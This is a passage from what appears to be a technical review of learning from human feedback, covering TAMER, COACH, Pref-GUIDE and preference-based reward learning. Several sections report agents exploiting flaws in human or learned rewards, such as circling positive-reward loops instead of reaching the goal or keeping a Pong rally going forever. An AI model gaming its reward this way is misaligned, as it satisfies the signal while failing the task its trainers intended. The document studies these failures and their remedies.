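These results help explain why earlier researchers chose low discount factors for human feedback, such as 0.7 for Cobot and 0.75 for the cake-baking robot. Loops can also cause trouble when the reward comes from comparisons instead of key presses. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examined agents that treat a learned advantage function as their reward. If the rewards around any loop add up to more than zero, the best policy in a task without random transitions is never to finish.

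### Making the task continue after the goal

One way to remove positive circuits is to make every signal negative. The agent then has a reason to end the run as soon as it can, so it may head for a pit if the pit is closer than the goal. Trainers also could no longer mark some endings as good. *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (2021) adds that removing praise may leave the agent with too little information for complex tasks, although agents have learned from brain signals that indicate only errors.

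Another option is to give the end of the task a positive value. The usual value of zero makes sense only if nothing worthwhile happens afterwards, but an animal that finishes one activity can start another. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) raises a similar doubt about whether people judge the time after a task to be worthless.

Knox and Stone made the task continuing by sending the agent from the goal back to the start. In the earlier example, an agent that keeps going to the goal now earns 0.5 on each of nineteen steps, then 10 on the next, and repeats this on every trip. At γ = 0.99, this is worth about 93, compared with 50 for circling.

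The change also stops general generosity from affecting the agent's choice. Suppose a trainer adds the same amount, c, to every signal. In a continuing task, every policy's return rises by c/(1 − γ), so the best policy stays the best. In an episodic task, a run of n steps gains

$$c\,\frac{1-\gamma^n}{1-\gamma}$$

which is larger for longer runs. A generous trainer therefore gives the agent a reason to delay finishing.

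In a continuing task, a far-sighted agent can still prefer a loop if the trainer praises the loop more per step than the whole trip to the goal. But the trainer no longer has to make one reward at the goal outweigh endless praise.

When Knox and Stone repeated the maze experiment as a continuing task with 107 people, agents performed about equally well at every discount factor (γ) below 1. The group at γ = 0.99 had the highest share of agents that reached the goal all five times. Trainers who gave relatively more praise no longer tended to have worse agents, and at discount factors up to 0.9 they tended to have better ones.

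### What a far-sighted agent can learn

If low discount factors avoid the problem and work just as well in the maze, using a high one needs another justification. Knox and Stone argue that a far-sighted agent can learn what the goal is, while an agent with γ = 0 can learn only which moves the trainer likes, so the trainer has to teach it every move.

A trainer's signals may specify a route without identifying the goal. Many participants said they trained in roughly this way, giving +1 for every correct move and −1 for every wrong one. By contrast, a reward of +1 for reaching the water and 0 for everything else specifies the goal and leaves the agent to find a route.

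Knox and Stone therefore tested what the successful agents had learned. They first started each agent from ten different squares off the best route. Of the 19 successful agents trained at γ = 0.99, 18 reached the goal from all ten. Agents trained with lower discount factors reached it less often, though they may also have had less experience of those squares.

The second test blocked the best route two squares before the goal, so the agent had to find a detour:

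| Discount factor in training | Agents that still reached the goal |
|---|---|
| Below 0.9 | none |
| 0.9 | 1 of 14 |
| 0.99 | 9 of 19 |
| 1 | 1 of 12 |

The trainers had not taught this detour, so the agents that found it had learned more than a fixed list of moves. But even at γ = 0.99, ten of the 19 agents failed, although they had learned the original task.

### Where the repair fails

VI-TAMER can update every state because the maze has only 30 of them. In a large task, an agent has to concentrate on states it can reach soon. Knox and Stone tested this with a second algorithm, aVI-TAMER, which simulated possible runs of 40 moves from the agent's current square and updated only the moves in those runs.

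With γ = 0.99 and a continuing task, the median VI-TAMER agent first reached the goal after 70 steps, while the median aVI-TAMER agent took 250. Knox and Stone think praise caused much of this difference. Praise raised the values of squares near the agent, while distant squares stayed at their initial value of zero. The agent therefore kept returning to familiar squares, and the trainer had no chance to praise moves near the goal.

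Higher starting values would make unfamiliar squares more attractive, but the agent might then explore so much that it seemed to ignore the trainer, wasting the trainer's time and patience. Knox and Stone suggested starting from an estimate of the average signal instead, but did not test this.

A continuing version of mountain car had mixed results too. With the same 19 reward models, agents did better than in the episodic version at every discount factor (γ) from 0.3 upwards. At γ = 0.99, they took an average of 153 fewer steps per trip. But they still performed badly above γ = 0.9.

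In a final maze experiment, Knox and Stone added a pit closer to the start than the goal. VI-TAMER with a continuing task again did best. But in the episodic version, aVI-TAMER agents were more likely than VI-TAMER agents to reach the goal ten times. Knox and Stone suspect that aVI-TAMER, the weaker planner, was less likely to find the positive circuits. When the reward favours the wrong behaviour, an agent that is worse at maximising it can do better at the task.

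They recommend a low discount factor for practical applications. They see continuing tasks with high discount factors as a research direction, because the benefits are larger but nobody had yet made the approach work reliably in complex tasks.

### Praise as a message

All these repairs still treat praise as something to maximise. In *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019) argue that people use praise to tell a learner which actions are correct. On this view, a biscuit for walking towards the house means "that was the right move", so the dog shouldn't walk away and return to earn another.

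In Ho and colleagues' first experiment, 39 people trained virtual dogs to follow a path to a house without entering the garden. They rated single moves on a scale from an electric shock to a few treats, and said whether a dog would prefer certain mixtures of punishment and reward to nothing. Based on these answers, 36 of the 39 had created at least one positive circuit, a loop that a dog would want to repeat. The average signal was close to zero, so these circuits arose without an overall bias towards praise.

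Many people rewarded correct moves and punished wrong ones. Others rewarded any move along the path, even in the wrong direction. Under both strategies, a learner could earn more reward by continuing to walk than by entering the house.

Ho and colleagues then tested whether people would change their feedback once a learner exploited it. In three versions of the experiment, each with 180 people, participants trained one of six learning algorithms. Four of the algorithms maximised reward, while the other two treated each piece of feedback as evidence about which policy the trainer wanted and used Bayes' rule to update the probability of each possible policy.

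People taught the whole task to the learners that interpreted feedback as evidence. The reward-maximising learners usually learned to stay on the path, but often didn't enter the house. Their trainers did not reduce the praise for intermediate steps any more than the other trainers did. Reward-maximising learners that could plan ahead were generally harder to train than those that couldn't, because they were better at finding loops that produced net positive reward.

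The experiments show that people's feedback suits a learner that interprets it, but are weaker evidence of what people intend. Some trainers may have wanted to create an incentive and failed to work out its consequences. The people who wrote rewards for the hungry and thirsty agent made a similar mistake, even though they had studied reinforcement learning.

Another finding complicates treating praise as a fixed label for a correct action. In a separate experiment, Ho and colleagues showed people a dog that improved over several days and then performed perfectly for a week. People kept praising its correct steps, but they praised the same steps less over time.

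## Do trainers judge the action itself or the improvement?

The people who watched Ho and colleagues' perfect dog for a week praised the same correct steps less and less as they grew used to seeing them. They may have been tired, or they may have been judging each step against the dog's usual behaviour. Feedback is *policy-dependent* if, as in the second case, it depends on the learner's current policy as well as on the action.

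The difference matters because an algorithm needs an assumption about what a key press measures before it can turn the press into a change in behaviour.

### Four readings of "good"

Suppose an agent has three possible actions in some state, with returns of 1, 2 and 3 if it behaves as well as possible afterwards. The trainer sees it take the action with return 2 several times during training.

| What the signal means | Signal for the middle action | Algorithms that assume this |
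|---|---|---|
| A reward, to be added to later rewards | The same each time | Q-learning, Cobot, VI-TAMER |
| The action's long-run value | 2 each time | TAMER |
| A label, right or wrong | "Wrong" each time | Advise, SABL |
| The advantage over current behaviour | Positive at first, negative later | COACH |

TAMER could go in either of the first two rows. In *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2019) class its signal as a reward because TAMER learns a function that replaces the programmed reward. But TAMER assumes the trainer has already taken the action's consequences into account, so MacGlashan and colleagues suggest treating the signal as an example of the action's long-run value.

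Advise and SABL both treat feedback as evidence about the policy the trainer wants, and SABL also learns how often a trainer responds. Researchers still use this interpretation of feedback. For example, *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) builds on Advise.

Simple tasks can't distinguish these readings. As Ho and colleagues point out, someone teaching a learner to press a particular lever once would reward that press whether they meant the reward as an incentive or a message. The loops in the last section distinguished rewards from messages. To distinguish advantage from the other three readings, an experimenter has to keep the action the same and change the learner's habits.

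### Why praise can turn into criticism

Using the returns of 1, 2 and 3, and assuming that the agent already behaves optimally everywhere else, the advantages are:

| The agent's habit in this state | Average return, V | Worst action | Middle action | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the worst action | 1 | 0 | +1 | +2 |
| Worst and best equally often | 2 | −1 | 0 | +1 |
| Best action 90% of the time, otherwise the worst | 2.8 | −1.8 | −0.8 | +0.2 |
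| Always the best action | 3 | −2 | −1 | 0 |

If the agent takes the best action with probability p and the worst one otherwise, V is 1 + 2p. The advantage of the middle action is then 2 − (1 + 2p), or 1 − 2p, which is positive when p is below one half and negative when p is above it. The advantage of the best action is 3 − (1 + 2p), or 2(1 − p), which shrinks to zero as p approaches 1.

MacGlashan and colleagues compare this pattern with the methods that animal trainers learn. Trainers reward a rough attempt at first, then punish the same attempt once the animal can do better. They give more for a big improvement than for a small one, and they reduce the rewards for a behaviour as the animal adopts it. Reducing the rewards saves effort, and the trainer never has to announce that training is over. Rewarding improvement also guides the learner while it is still far from the right behaviour.

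### The same step from three dogs

MacGlashan and colleagues tested whether ordinary people do this too. They recruited participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and asked them to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square as fast as possible without crossing green ones. A "bad" dog walked straight through the green squares, an "alright" dog avoided them but took a detour, and a "good" dog took the shortest permitted route.

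Each participant was told which of the three types their dog was, and saw it behave that way for two episodes. In the third episode, every dog took the detour. The dogs followed a script, so feedback had no effect on them. After each step, the participant set a slider between −50 (punishment) and +50 (reward). The experiment compared the three groups' feedback on the first step of the third episode, when every dog took the same action.

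| Earlier behaviour | What advantage predicts | Mean feedback | Median feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | Praise | +9.8 | +24 |
| Alright | About zero | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | Criticism | −10.8 | −18 |

Feedback in each group differed significantly from zero. The evidence was weakest for the formerly bad dogs, where the p-value was just under 0.05 in a one-sided test and would have been above 0.05 in a two-sided test. The comparison between groups is more convincing, because the formerly bad dogs received significantly better feedback than each of the other groups (p < 0.01, corrected for multiple comparisons).

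A fixed value or label can't explain why one group of trainers praised the same step that the other two criticized. Tiredness can't explain it either, because all three groups had watched the same number of episodes.

But the results don't match the advantage function closely. Dogs that always took the detour had an advantage of zero when they took it again, yet they received the harshest feedback on average. Dogs that had got worse should have received even harsher feedback, but theirs was milder, though not significantly so. A simpler rule, in which trainers praise improvement and criticise anything else that falls short of the goal, fits the data at least as well. The participants may also have been annoyed at dogs that kept repeating a mistake they had already punished.

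The experiment covers one step in one task, and the paper doesn't state how many people took part. The experiment shows that a learner's past behaviour can change the sign of people's feedback, but it doesn't show that people calculate an advantage.

### From the policy gradient to COACH

MacGlashan and colleagues based an algorithm, COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), on the interpretation of feedback as advantage. In an actor-critic method, the actor chooses actions and the critic estimates how much better or worse each one was than expected, and in COACH the human trainer is the critic.

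The policy π(a|s) depends on a list of adjustable numbers, θ. Let ρ be the policy's expected return from the start. The gradient ∇ρ is the direction in which to change θ to raise ρ fastest. A standard theorem from 1999 gives it as

$$\nabla \rho = \sum_s d(s) \sum_a \nabla \pi(a \mid s)\, Q(s,a)$$

where d(s) is how often the agent visits state s, with later visits discounted. In words, the agent should make an action more likely in proportion to its return.

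An agent can't add up every state and action, but it can estimate the sum from its own experience. Multiplying and dividing by π(a|s) turns the inner sum into an average over the actions that the agent actually takes:

$$\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\, \frac{\nabla \pi(a \mid s)}{\pi(a \mid s)}\, Q(s,a)$$

Each time the agent takes an action, it can change θ by the fraction times Q. Dividing by π(a|s) makes up for the agent trying unlikely actions less often.

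Subtracting V(s) from Q(s, a) doesn't change this average, because V(s) is the same for every action and the probabilities always add up to 1:

$$\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\, \frac{\nabla \pi(a \mid s)}{\pi(a \mid s)}\, V(s) = V(s)\, \nabla \sum_a \pi(a \mid s) = V(s)\, \nabla 1 = 0$$

The agent can therefore use the advantage, Q − V, in place of Q. COACH replaces the advantage with the trainer's feedback, f:

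$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\, f\, \frac{\nabla \pi(a \mid s)}{\pi(a \mid s)}$$

Suppose the robot in the corridor has one preference number for left and one for right. Both start at zero, so the softmax formula gives each direction a probability of 0.5. The robot goes right, and the trainer gives +1. With α = 0.2, the preference for right rises by 0.2 × (1 − 0.5), or 0.1, and the preference for left falls by 0.1. The probability of going right rises to 0.55. If the trainer gives no feedback, f is 0 and the preferences don't change, so a trainer can stop praising a habit the robot has learned without weakening it.

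The same praise has less effect on an existing habit. If the robot already goes right 95% of the time, another +1 raises that probability only to about 95.1%, and criticism lowers it only to about 94.9%.

If the feedback equals the advantage on average, the updates lead to a local optimum, a policy that no small change would improve. The trainer would need to know the agent's policy to give exactly that feedback, but people have to guess the policy from what they have seen the agent do.

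### Traces and delay

The basic rule credits only the latest action, but people react late and often want to judge a whole sequence. For real-time use, MacGlashan and colleagues added a delay of d steps and an *eligibility trace*, e, which is a fading record of recent actions:

$$e \leftarrow \lambda e + \frac{\nabla \pi(a_{t-d} \mid s_{t-d})}{\pi(a_{t-d} \mid s_{t-d})}, \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha f e$$

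At each step, the agent multiplies its record of past actions by λ, a number between 0 and 1, and adds the action from d steps ago. Feedback then changes the policy for every action in the record, with less effect on older ones.

On a robot that acted every 33 milliseconds, setting d to 6 gave the trainer about 0.2 seconds to react. With λ = 0.95, an action keeps about a fifth of its weight after one second. A second trace with λ = 0.9999, in which an action keeps more than 80% of its weight after a minute, let the trainer reward a long series of actions at once.

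### What happens when the assumption is wrong

To compare the algorithms, MacGlashan and colleagues wrote programs that gave three kinds of feedback. The agent had to cross an 8-by-5 grid while avoiding a row of penalty squares. They ran each algorithm with each kind of feedback 99 times.

| Simulated feedback | Q-learning | TAMER | COACH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward: +5 at the goal, −1 on penalty squares | Learned well | Could fail to learn | Poor without a trace, reasonable with one |
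| As above, plus +1 for every correct action | Went in circles | Slightly the best | Good |
| Advantage | Slow, and 14% of runs still did badly after 100 episodes | Bad at first, and 29% of runs never improved | Best |

Each algorithm did best with the feedback it was designed for. COACH handled the other kinds best, although it needed a trace for the task reward. The TAMER in this test was simpler than Knox and Stone's original. It added up all the feedback for each action, whereas the original corrects its prediction of the next signal and so might have handled changing feedback better.

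No people took part in this comparison, so it shows how much harm a wrong assumption does, but not which assumption is right. Zhang and colleagues note that the kind of feedback can vary with the task and the trainer, and that instructions can change it. They suggest building agents that work with every kind of feedback or infer which kind a trainer is giving.

*Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (Shah, Halpern and colleagues, 2021) took up the first suggestion. It considered a trainer who gives the immediate reward for each action, one who gives 1 for a correct action and 0 for a wrong one, and one who gives the advantage.

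They found that the original COACH can settle on the wrong policy with the first two trainers because its updates leave out the discount factor, γ. In their example, going left is worth about 14 when γ is close to 1 and about 4 when it is close to 0, while going right is worth 10. Left is better only when γ is above 0.6, but COACH behaves as if γ were 1.

Shah and colleagues' version, E-COACH, multiplies the update at step t by γᵗ and uses a trace that never decays, so each action gets credit for all the feedback that follows it. If the feedback is reward, the sum of that feedback is an estimate of Q. If the feedback is advantage, the later advantages average to zero and only the action's own advantage remains. The same update therefore works with both kinds of feedback. They proved that it converges in both cases, though possibly to a policy that is only locally optimal.

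Their proof for right-or-wrong labels is less reassuring because it gives the correct policy a total of 1 + γ + γ² + ..., which doesn't describe a task that stops at the goal. In such a task, the labels can create positive circuits, which made Q-learning fail in MacGlashan and colleagues' test. In Shah and colleagues' simulation on a 10-by-10 grid, both E-COACH and Q-learning did well with all three kinds of feedback.

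### Teaching a robot in two minutes

MacGlashan and colleagues also tried COACH on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera. The trainer used a game controller to send +1, −1 or +4, and the +4 button used the long trace. The robot could drive forwards or backwards, turn either way or do nothing. It learned five behaviours involving a pink ball and a cylinder with an orange top:

- approach the ball when it was far away and back off when it was near
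- back off from the ball when it was near and turn away when it was far
- follow the ball
- go back and forth between the ball and the cylinder
- go to the cylinder

The trainer taught each behaviour in under two minutes, including the time to check that it worked. For the last one, the trainer taught the robot to follow the ball, used the ball to lead it to the cylinder, and then pressed +4 to reward the whole approach. After that, the robot went to the cylinder without the ball.

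With TAMER, the robot learned the first three behaviours but not the last two. It tended to forget earlier lessons while learning new ones, and TAMER had no way to reward a long series of actions.

The trainer was one of the paper's authors and deliberately gave the kind of feedback that COACH assumes. The researchers had also designed image features around the colours of the two objects. The study shows that COACH can learn quickly on a real robot from someone who understands the algorithm, but gives little evidence of how well it would learn from an ordinary user.

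### When praise makes TAMER unlearn

MacGlashan and colleagues set up a case to explain the forgetting. They wanted the robot to stay still whenever it saw the ball and to move forward if it saw only the cylinder. They first taught it to stay by pressing the reward button many times in quick succession, which TAMER added up into one large signal, and then taught it to move forward for the cylinder. When they showed it both objects, it correctly stayed still. After they rewarded it once for staying, it drove forward.

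TAMER learns to predict the size of the trainer's signal for each action. Suppose it predicts 3 for staying and 2.5 for moving forward. If the agent stays and the trainer gives +1, TAMER lowers its prediction for staying. A step 30% of the way towards the new signal brings that prediction down to 2.4, so moving forward now has the higher prediction. By contrast, any positive signal in COACH makes the praised action more likely.

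People tend to give weaker praise as a learner improves, and TAMER treats weaker praise as evidence that the action has become worse. A trainer whose feedback was always equally strong would avoid this failure.

### COACH with a neural network

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, Arumugam, Lee and colleagues (2019) replaced the hand-made image features with a neural network. They tested the resulting method, Deep COACH, in the video game Minecraft. As in Deep TAMER, they first trained part of the network to compress images and then froze that part. The agent also stored short stretches of behaviour, each ending in a signal from the trainer, and learned from them repeatedly.

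They added a term that keeps the action probabilities close together, so a few feedback signals can change which action is most likely. This addresses the weakness in the corridor example, where criticism barely affected a strong habit. In Minecraft, the original COACH sometimes got stuck repeating one action, and no amount of feedback could change it.

In one task, the agent had to find a gold block in the middle of a room. Deep COACH and Deep TAMER both learned this within a few episodes, while the original COACH did not learn it reliably. In the other task, the agent had to keep walking clockwise round the edge of the room. Arumugam and colleagues point out that an ordinary agent with a reward at each corner would wait at one corner and collect the reward there. Deep COACH learned to patrol, with occasional lapses that it usually corrected. Deep TAMER went round but stopped often, and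 in some trials it forgot what it had learned and never recovered.

Training took 10 to 15 minutes and fewer than 100 feedback signals, which trainers gave less often as the agent improved. Most signals in the gold-block task were criticism, whereas people in the earlier studies mostly gave praise. However, the only trainers were two of the authors, and each task had only three to five trials. Arumugam and colleagues left tests with inexperienced trainers to later work.

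### Trainers whose standards drift

If people judge an agent against its usual behaviour, scores from the second and ninth minutes of training are on different scales. A reward model that learns from both will receive contradictory examples. To address this problem, Ji and Chen designed Pref-GUIDE, which reuses the scores from the GUIDE study.

To look for drift in the scores, Ji and Chen picked eight moments in each game and matched each one with the most similar-looking moment at least 100 steps away. The scores for the two moments often differed widely. Ji and Chen suggest that people reward exploration early and later expect the agent to head for the goal. Lapses of attention could produce the same mismatch, so the comparison shows that the scores are inconsistent but not why.

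Pref-GUIDE assumes that a person's standard stays roughly the same for five seconds. If a score is the quality of the behaviour minus a standard b, then the difference between two scores given close together is

$$(q_1 - b) - (q_2 - b) = q_1 - q_2$$

and the standard cancels. A five-second window holds ten scored clips, which make 45 pairs. Pref-GUIDE records which clip in each pair had the higher score, or a tie if the scores differ by less than 5% of the range, and fits a reward model to these comparisons. The agent then trains with that model after the person has left, for 15 minutes in the bowling game and 50 minutes in the two maze games.

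For the 15 people who did best on a set of cognitive tests, comparing nearby scores worked better in all three games than GUIDE's method of predicting the scores directly. When Ji and Chen included all 50 people, it did slightly worse than GUIDE in the treasure-hunting maze. Comparing nearby scores removes a slow drift in standards, but it can't correct feedback that is careless from one second to the next.

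Combining the 50 people's reward models by voting worked best overall, and it did about as well with all 50 people as with the top 15. This method recorded how strongly the models agreed on each pair, which worked better than a simple majority. Training one model on everyone's comparisons did better in bowling but worse in both mazes, where people's judgements conflicted more.

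## How do comparisons between short clips become a reward function?

Pref-GUIDE turned people's scores into comparisons after the sessions were over. Eight years earlier, Christiano, Leike and colleagues had asked people for comparisons directly in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). A person watches two short clips of the agent and picks the better one. A neural network learns a reward function that explains the person's choices, and the agent maximises that reward.

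Live scoring was impractical because deep reinforcement learning, which trains large neural networks, needs far more experience than anyone can watch. The Atari agents trained for 50 million steps, more than 900 hours of play at normal speed. COACH learns only while a trainer is giving feedback, so someone would have had to watch all 900 hours. With comparisons, people saw at most 275,000 of those steps, about half of one percent, and the reward model scored the rest.

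Christiano and colleagues also had the impression, from running their experiments, that people could compare clips more consistently than score them. They didn't measure this, but it agrees with the inconsistent scores that Ji and Chen later found.

### Acting, comparing and fitting

Three processes run at the same time. In one, the agent acts, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts its policy to maximize predicted reward. The predictions change as the reward model learns, so Christiano and colleagues chose policy-gradient methods (the family that includes COACH), which work well with a changing reward.

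A person compares pairs of clips cut from the agent's behaviour. Each clip lasts one to two seconds, which is 25 steps in an Atari game and 15 to 60 steps for a simulated robot. The person can choose the left clip, the right clip, "tie" or "can't tell". A tie counts as half a vote for each clip, and the system discards any pair marked "can't tell". Contractors took three to five seconds per pair.

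The remaining process fits the reward model to the answers. Christiano and colleagues trained three reward models on different random samples of the comparisons and used the average of their predictions as the agent's reward. To choose which clips people would compare, they collected ten times as many pairs as they needed and picked the ones on which the three models disagreed most.

People were asked for comparisons less often as training went on. A quarter of the comparisons for the robots showed an agent that was still moving at random.

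### From choices to numbers

The person never gives a number, so the reward model has to work backwards from choices. Christiano and colleagues used a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It adds up the predicted reward r̂ over the steps of each clip and turns the two sums into a probability that the person prefers clip 1:

$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{\sum \hat{r}_1}}{e^{\sum \hat{r}_1} + e^{\sum \hat{r}_2}}$$

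If the predicted sums are 2 and 1, the probability is 7.39/(7.39 + 2.72), or 73%. Only the difference between the sums matters, so sums of 102 and 101 also give 73%. Elo ratings in chess work the same way, with the difference between two players' ratings giving each player's chance of winning.

Once the person has answered, the loss is −ln P, where P is the probability that the model gave to that answer. Training changes the network to make the total loss smaller. Christiano and colleagues made one adjustment, which was to assume that people answer at random 10% of the time. This changes each probability from P to 0.9P + 0.05:

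| Person's answer | Probability | Loss | Probability with 10% random answers | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First clip | 0.73 | 0.31 | 0.71 | 0.35 |
| Second clip | 0.27 | 1.31 | 0.29 | 1.23 |

The adjustment makes little difference here, but it matters when one clip is obviously better. With sums of 10 and 0, the original formula gives the second clip a probability of about 0.00005, so pressing the wrong key would produce a loss of 10. With the adjustment, every answer has a probability of at least 0.05, so the loss can't exceed 3 and one mistake can't distort the reward model much.

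A single comparison doesn't show which moment in the clip decided the choice, so training raises the predicted reward across the whole preferred clip and lowers it across the other one. Over many comparisons, the kinds of steps that often appear in preferred clips get higher rewards.

In the corridor, suppose a person compares clips of two moves right with clips of two moves left, and picks the moves right nine times in ten. If the reward depends only on direction and the person never answers at random, the best fit satisfies

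$$2\,(\hat{r}_{\text{right}} - \hat{r}_{\text{left}}) = \ln 9$$

so a move right is worth about 1.1 more than a move left.

### Results on robots and Atari games

Christiano and colleagues first tested their method on tasks that already had a programmed reward, which they hid from the agent and used to measure its performance. They also ran the method with a program in place of the human judges. The program always picked the clip with the higher programmed reward, which let them separate the method's limits from people's mistakes.

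On eight simulated robot tasks, learning from 700 comparisons nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning with the true reward. With 1,400 simulated answers, the method did slightly better than ordinary reinforcement learning. People's answers ranged from half as useful as the simulated ones to equally useful, except on Ant, a task with a four-legged robot. People's answers worked better there, apparently because the instructions asked them to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright.

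The seven Atari games were harder. Contractors made 5,500 comparisons per game, which took about five hours, and the results varied:

| Game | Compared with reinforcement learning on the true reward |
|---|---|
| BeamRider, Pong | Matched or came close with 3,300 simulated answers |
| Seaquest | Nearly as good with simulated answers, but slower |
| Q*bert | Nearly as good with simulated answers, but failed to clear the first level with people's |
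| Space Invaders, Breakout | Improved a lot, but never caught up with simulated answers |
| Enduro | Better with people's answers |

In Enduro, a driving game, an agent that explores at random seldom passes another car and so seldom earns points. People favoured any progress towards passing, which worked as reward shaping. In Q*bert, the short clips may have been too confusing for people to judge.

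Each result with human answers comes from a single run, so small differences mean little. The contractors' instructions also described much of the programmed reward. For the one-legged Hopper, they were told to prefer the robot that moved further to the right and to break ties by height. These experiments therefore tested whether comparisons can convey an objective that someone has already defined.

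The backflip was a better test of the original problem, because nobody had a standard reward for it. One of the researchers compared about 900 pairs of clips in under an hour, less than half the time it had taken to write OpenAI's formula by hand. Over about 70 hours of simulated experience, Hopper learned to flip, land upright and flip again. The team also used 800 comparisons to train a two-legged robot to move forward on one leg, and about 1,300 to train a car in Enduro to stay level with other cars. The researchers gave all this feedback themselves and judged the results by eye.

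People's time was no longer the main obstacle. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 comparisons for an Atari game cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, while the computing cost $25. A follow-up, *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), added recordings of expert play. The agent first learned to imitate the expert, then improved using a learned reward.

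### Which parts of the method mattered

Christiano and colleagues then removed one part of the method at a time, using simulated answers. The method failed most strikingly when they collected all the comparisons at the beginning. The reward model learned only about the clumsy behaviour of an untrained agent, so it predicted poorly in the situations that a better agent reached. In Pong, one agent learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, so it kept up the same rally indefinitely. Later comparisons can correct such mistakes because people see what the agent is now doing, but this doesn't establish whether they are enough to stop agents from exploiting a learned reward.

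Comparisons also worked much better than scores on the robot tasks, even though the simulated scores were exact. This was probably because the size of the rewards varied a lot, which made exact totals hard to predict. On Atari, where the researchers had reduced every reward to roughly its sign, neither kind of feedback was consistently better. No people took part in this test, so it doesn't show whether human comparisons are more consistent than human scores.

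In the robot tasks, comparing clips was far more informative than comparing single frames. Longer clips gave more information per comparison but less per frame. People needed some time to understand even a very short clip, so the researchers chose the shortest clips that were long enough to justify that time. Choosing pairs by disagreement between the reward models worked less well, and on some tasks it did worse than choosing pairs at random.

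*PrefMoE* (2026) and *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) both still start from the 2017 formula. *Robometer* (2026), a reward model for robots, instead processes two videos together to predict which one is better. Trained this way, its rewards scored 0.66 at ranking robot behaviour, where 1 is a perfect ranking, compared with 0.33 when each video was scored separately under Bradley–Terry.

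### What comparisons leave undetermined

Like the subtraction in Pref-GUIDE, the Bradley–Terry formula cancels whatever the two clips have in common, including the absolute level of reward, which the agent may need. If every step's reward rises by c, the sum over a clip of L steps rises by cL. Both clips have the same length, so the difference between their sums doesn't change, and neither do the predicted choices. Comparisons of this kind can therefore show only whether one step is better than another, not whether a step is good or bad in itself.

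In the corridor without its prizes, any two rewards that differ by 1.1 explain the person's choices equally well. But they lead to different behaviour from square 3, here without discounting:

| Reward for a move right | Reward for a move left | Best plan |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0 | Never finish |
| −0.1 | −1.2 | Go right to square 14, for a total of −1.1 |
| −2 | −3.1 | Go left to square 0, for a total of −9.3 |

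With the first pair of rewards, the robot earns a net reward each time it paces back and forth. With the last pair, every move is penalized so heavily that the robot takes the shortest way out, even though the person preferred moves to the right.

The zero point of the learned reward matters only when runs can differ in length. Christiano and colleagues removed all variable-length episodes from their tasks because ending an episode when a robot falls over already reveals that falling is bad. This also made the missing zero point harmless. Where episodes do end, *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* reports that the standard method performed catastrophically in grid worlds. One remedy is to include clips that continue past the end of a run, with the reward after that point fixed at zero. Comparing such a clip with one in which the robot is still moving gives the model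 a fixed reference point.

The formula also gives every step in a clip the same weight, as if people didn't care when things happened within it. This hardly matters over two seconds, since even with γ = 0.99 the last of 25 steps would keep 79% of its weight. The more serious problem is that the researchers still have to choose the γ that the agent uses over the whole task, and in the original corridor that choice alone determines which prize is worth walking to. If clips are only one step long, γ drops out of the formula, so no number of comparisons can reveal it.

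Perfectly consistent answers can also fail to show how much better one outcome is than another. Suppose a gamble is equally likely to lose 10 or win w, and the alternative is a certain 0. A person who judges each clip by its outcome prefers the win to the 0 and the 0 to the loss, whether w is 9 or 11. But the gamble is worth taking only if w is more than 10. Some inconsistency helps, because a clip that people choose 60% of the time is better than its alternative by a smaller margin than one they choose 90% of the time.

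### Judging by regret

The formula also assumes that people judge a clip by the sum of the rewards in it. Suppose every move in the corridor gives a reward of −1 and the run ends only at square 14. One clip shows the robot moving right from square 5 to square 7, and another shows it moving left from 7 to 5. Both sums are −2, so the formula predicts that people will choose each clip half the time, but most people would surely prefer the one where the robot gets closer to square 14.

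In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) proposed that people judge by *regret*, which measures how far a clip falls short of the best possible behaviour. When moves involve no chance, it is

$$\text{regret} = V^*(\text{start}) - \big[\text{sum of rewards} + V^*(\text{end})\big]$$

where V* is the value of a state under the best policy. Here V*(5) is −9 and V*(7) is −7. Moving right has a regret of −9 − (−2 − 7) = 0, and moving left has a regret of −7 − (−2 − 9) = 4. If minus the regret replaces the summed reward in the Bradley–Terry formula, the chance of preferring the first clip rises from 50% to 98%.

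A clip's regret is also the negative of the sum of its advantages, measured relative to the best behaviour rather than the agent's current behaviour, which COACH uses. When outcomes involve chance, the general form of regret depends on the decision and not on luck, so buying a lottery ticket counts as an equally bad decision whether the ticket wins or loses.

To test the idea, the researchers taught people a game in which a delivery van drives around a grid. Reaching the destination earned $50, hitting a sheep cost $50, and road surfaces, coins and roadblocks had smaller effects. Because everyone had learned the same reward, the researchers could calculate the sum and the regret of every clip. They collected 1,812 comparisons from 50 people:

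| Model | Average loss | Typical probability given to the person's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | 0.69 | 50% |
| Summed reward | 0.62 | 54% |
| Regret | 0.57 | 57% |

The last column converts the average loss back into a probability. Regret predicted people's answers better, but neither model did much better than a coin toss, either because many pairs were close calls or because people also considered other things. A more direct test supports part of the regret model. Among pairs with the same difference in summed reward, people tended to prefer the clip that left the van in a better position relative to where it started.

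With few comparisons, fitting rewards with the regret model also produced near-optimal driving more often than fitting them with the summed-reward model. With about 180 or more, both models always produced near-optimal driving. However, the researchers had collected some of the comparisons specifically to help the summed-reward model, which did worse than random driving without them.

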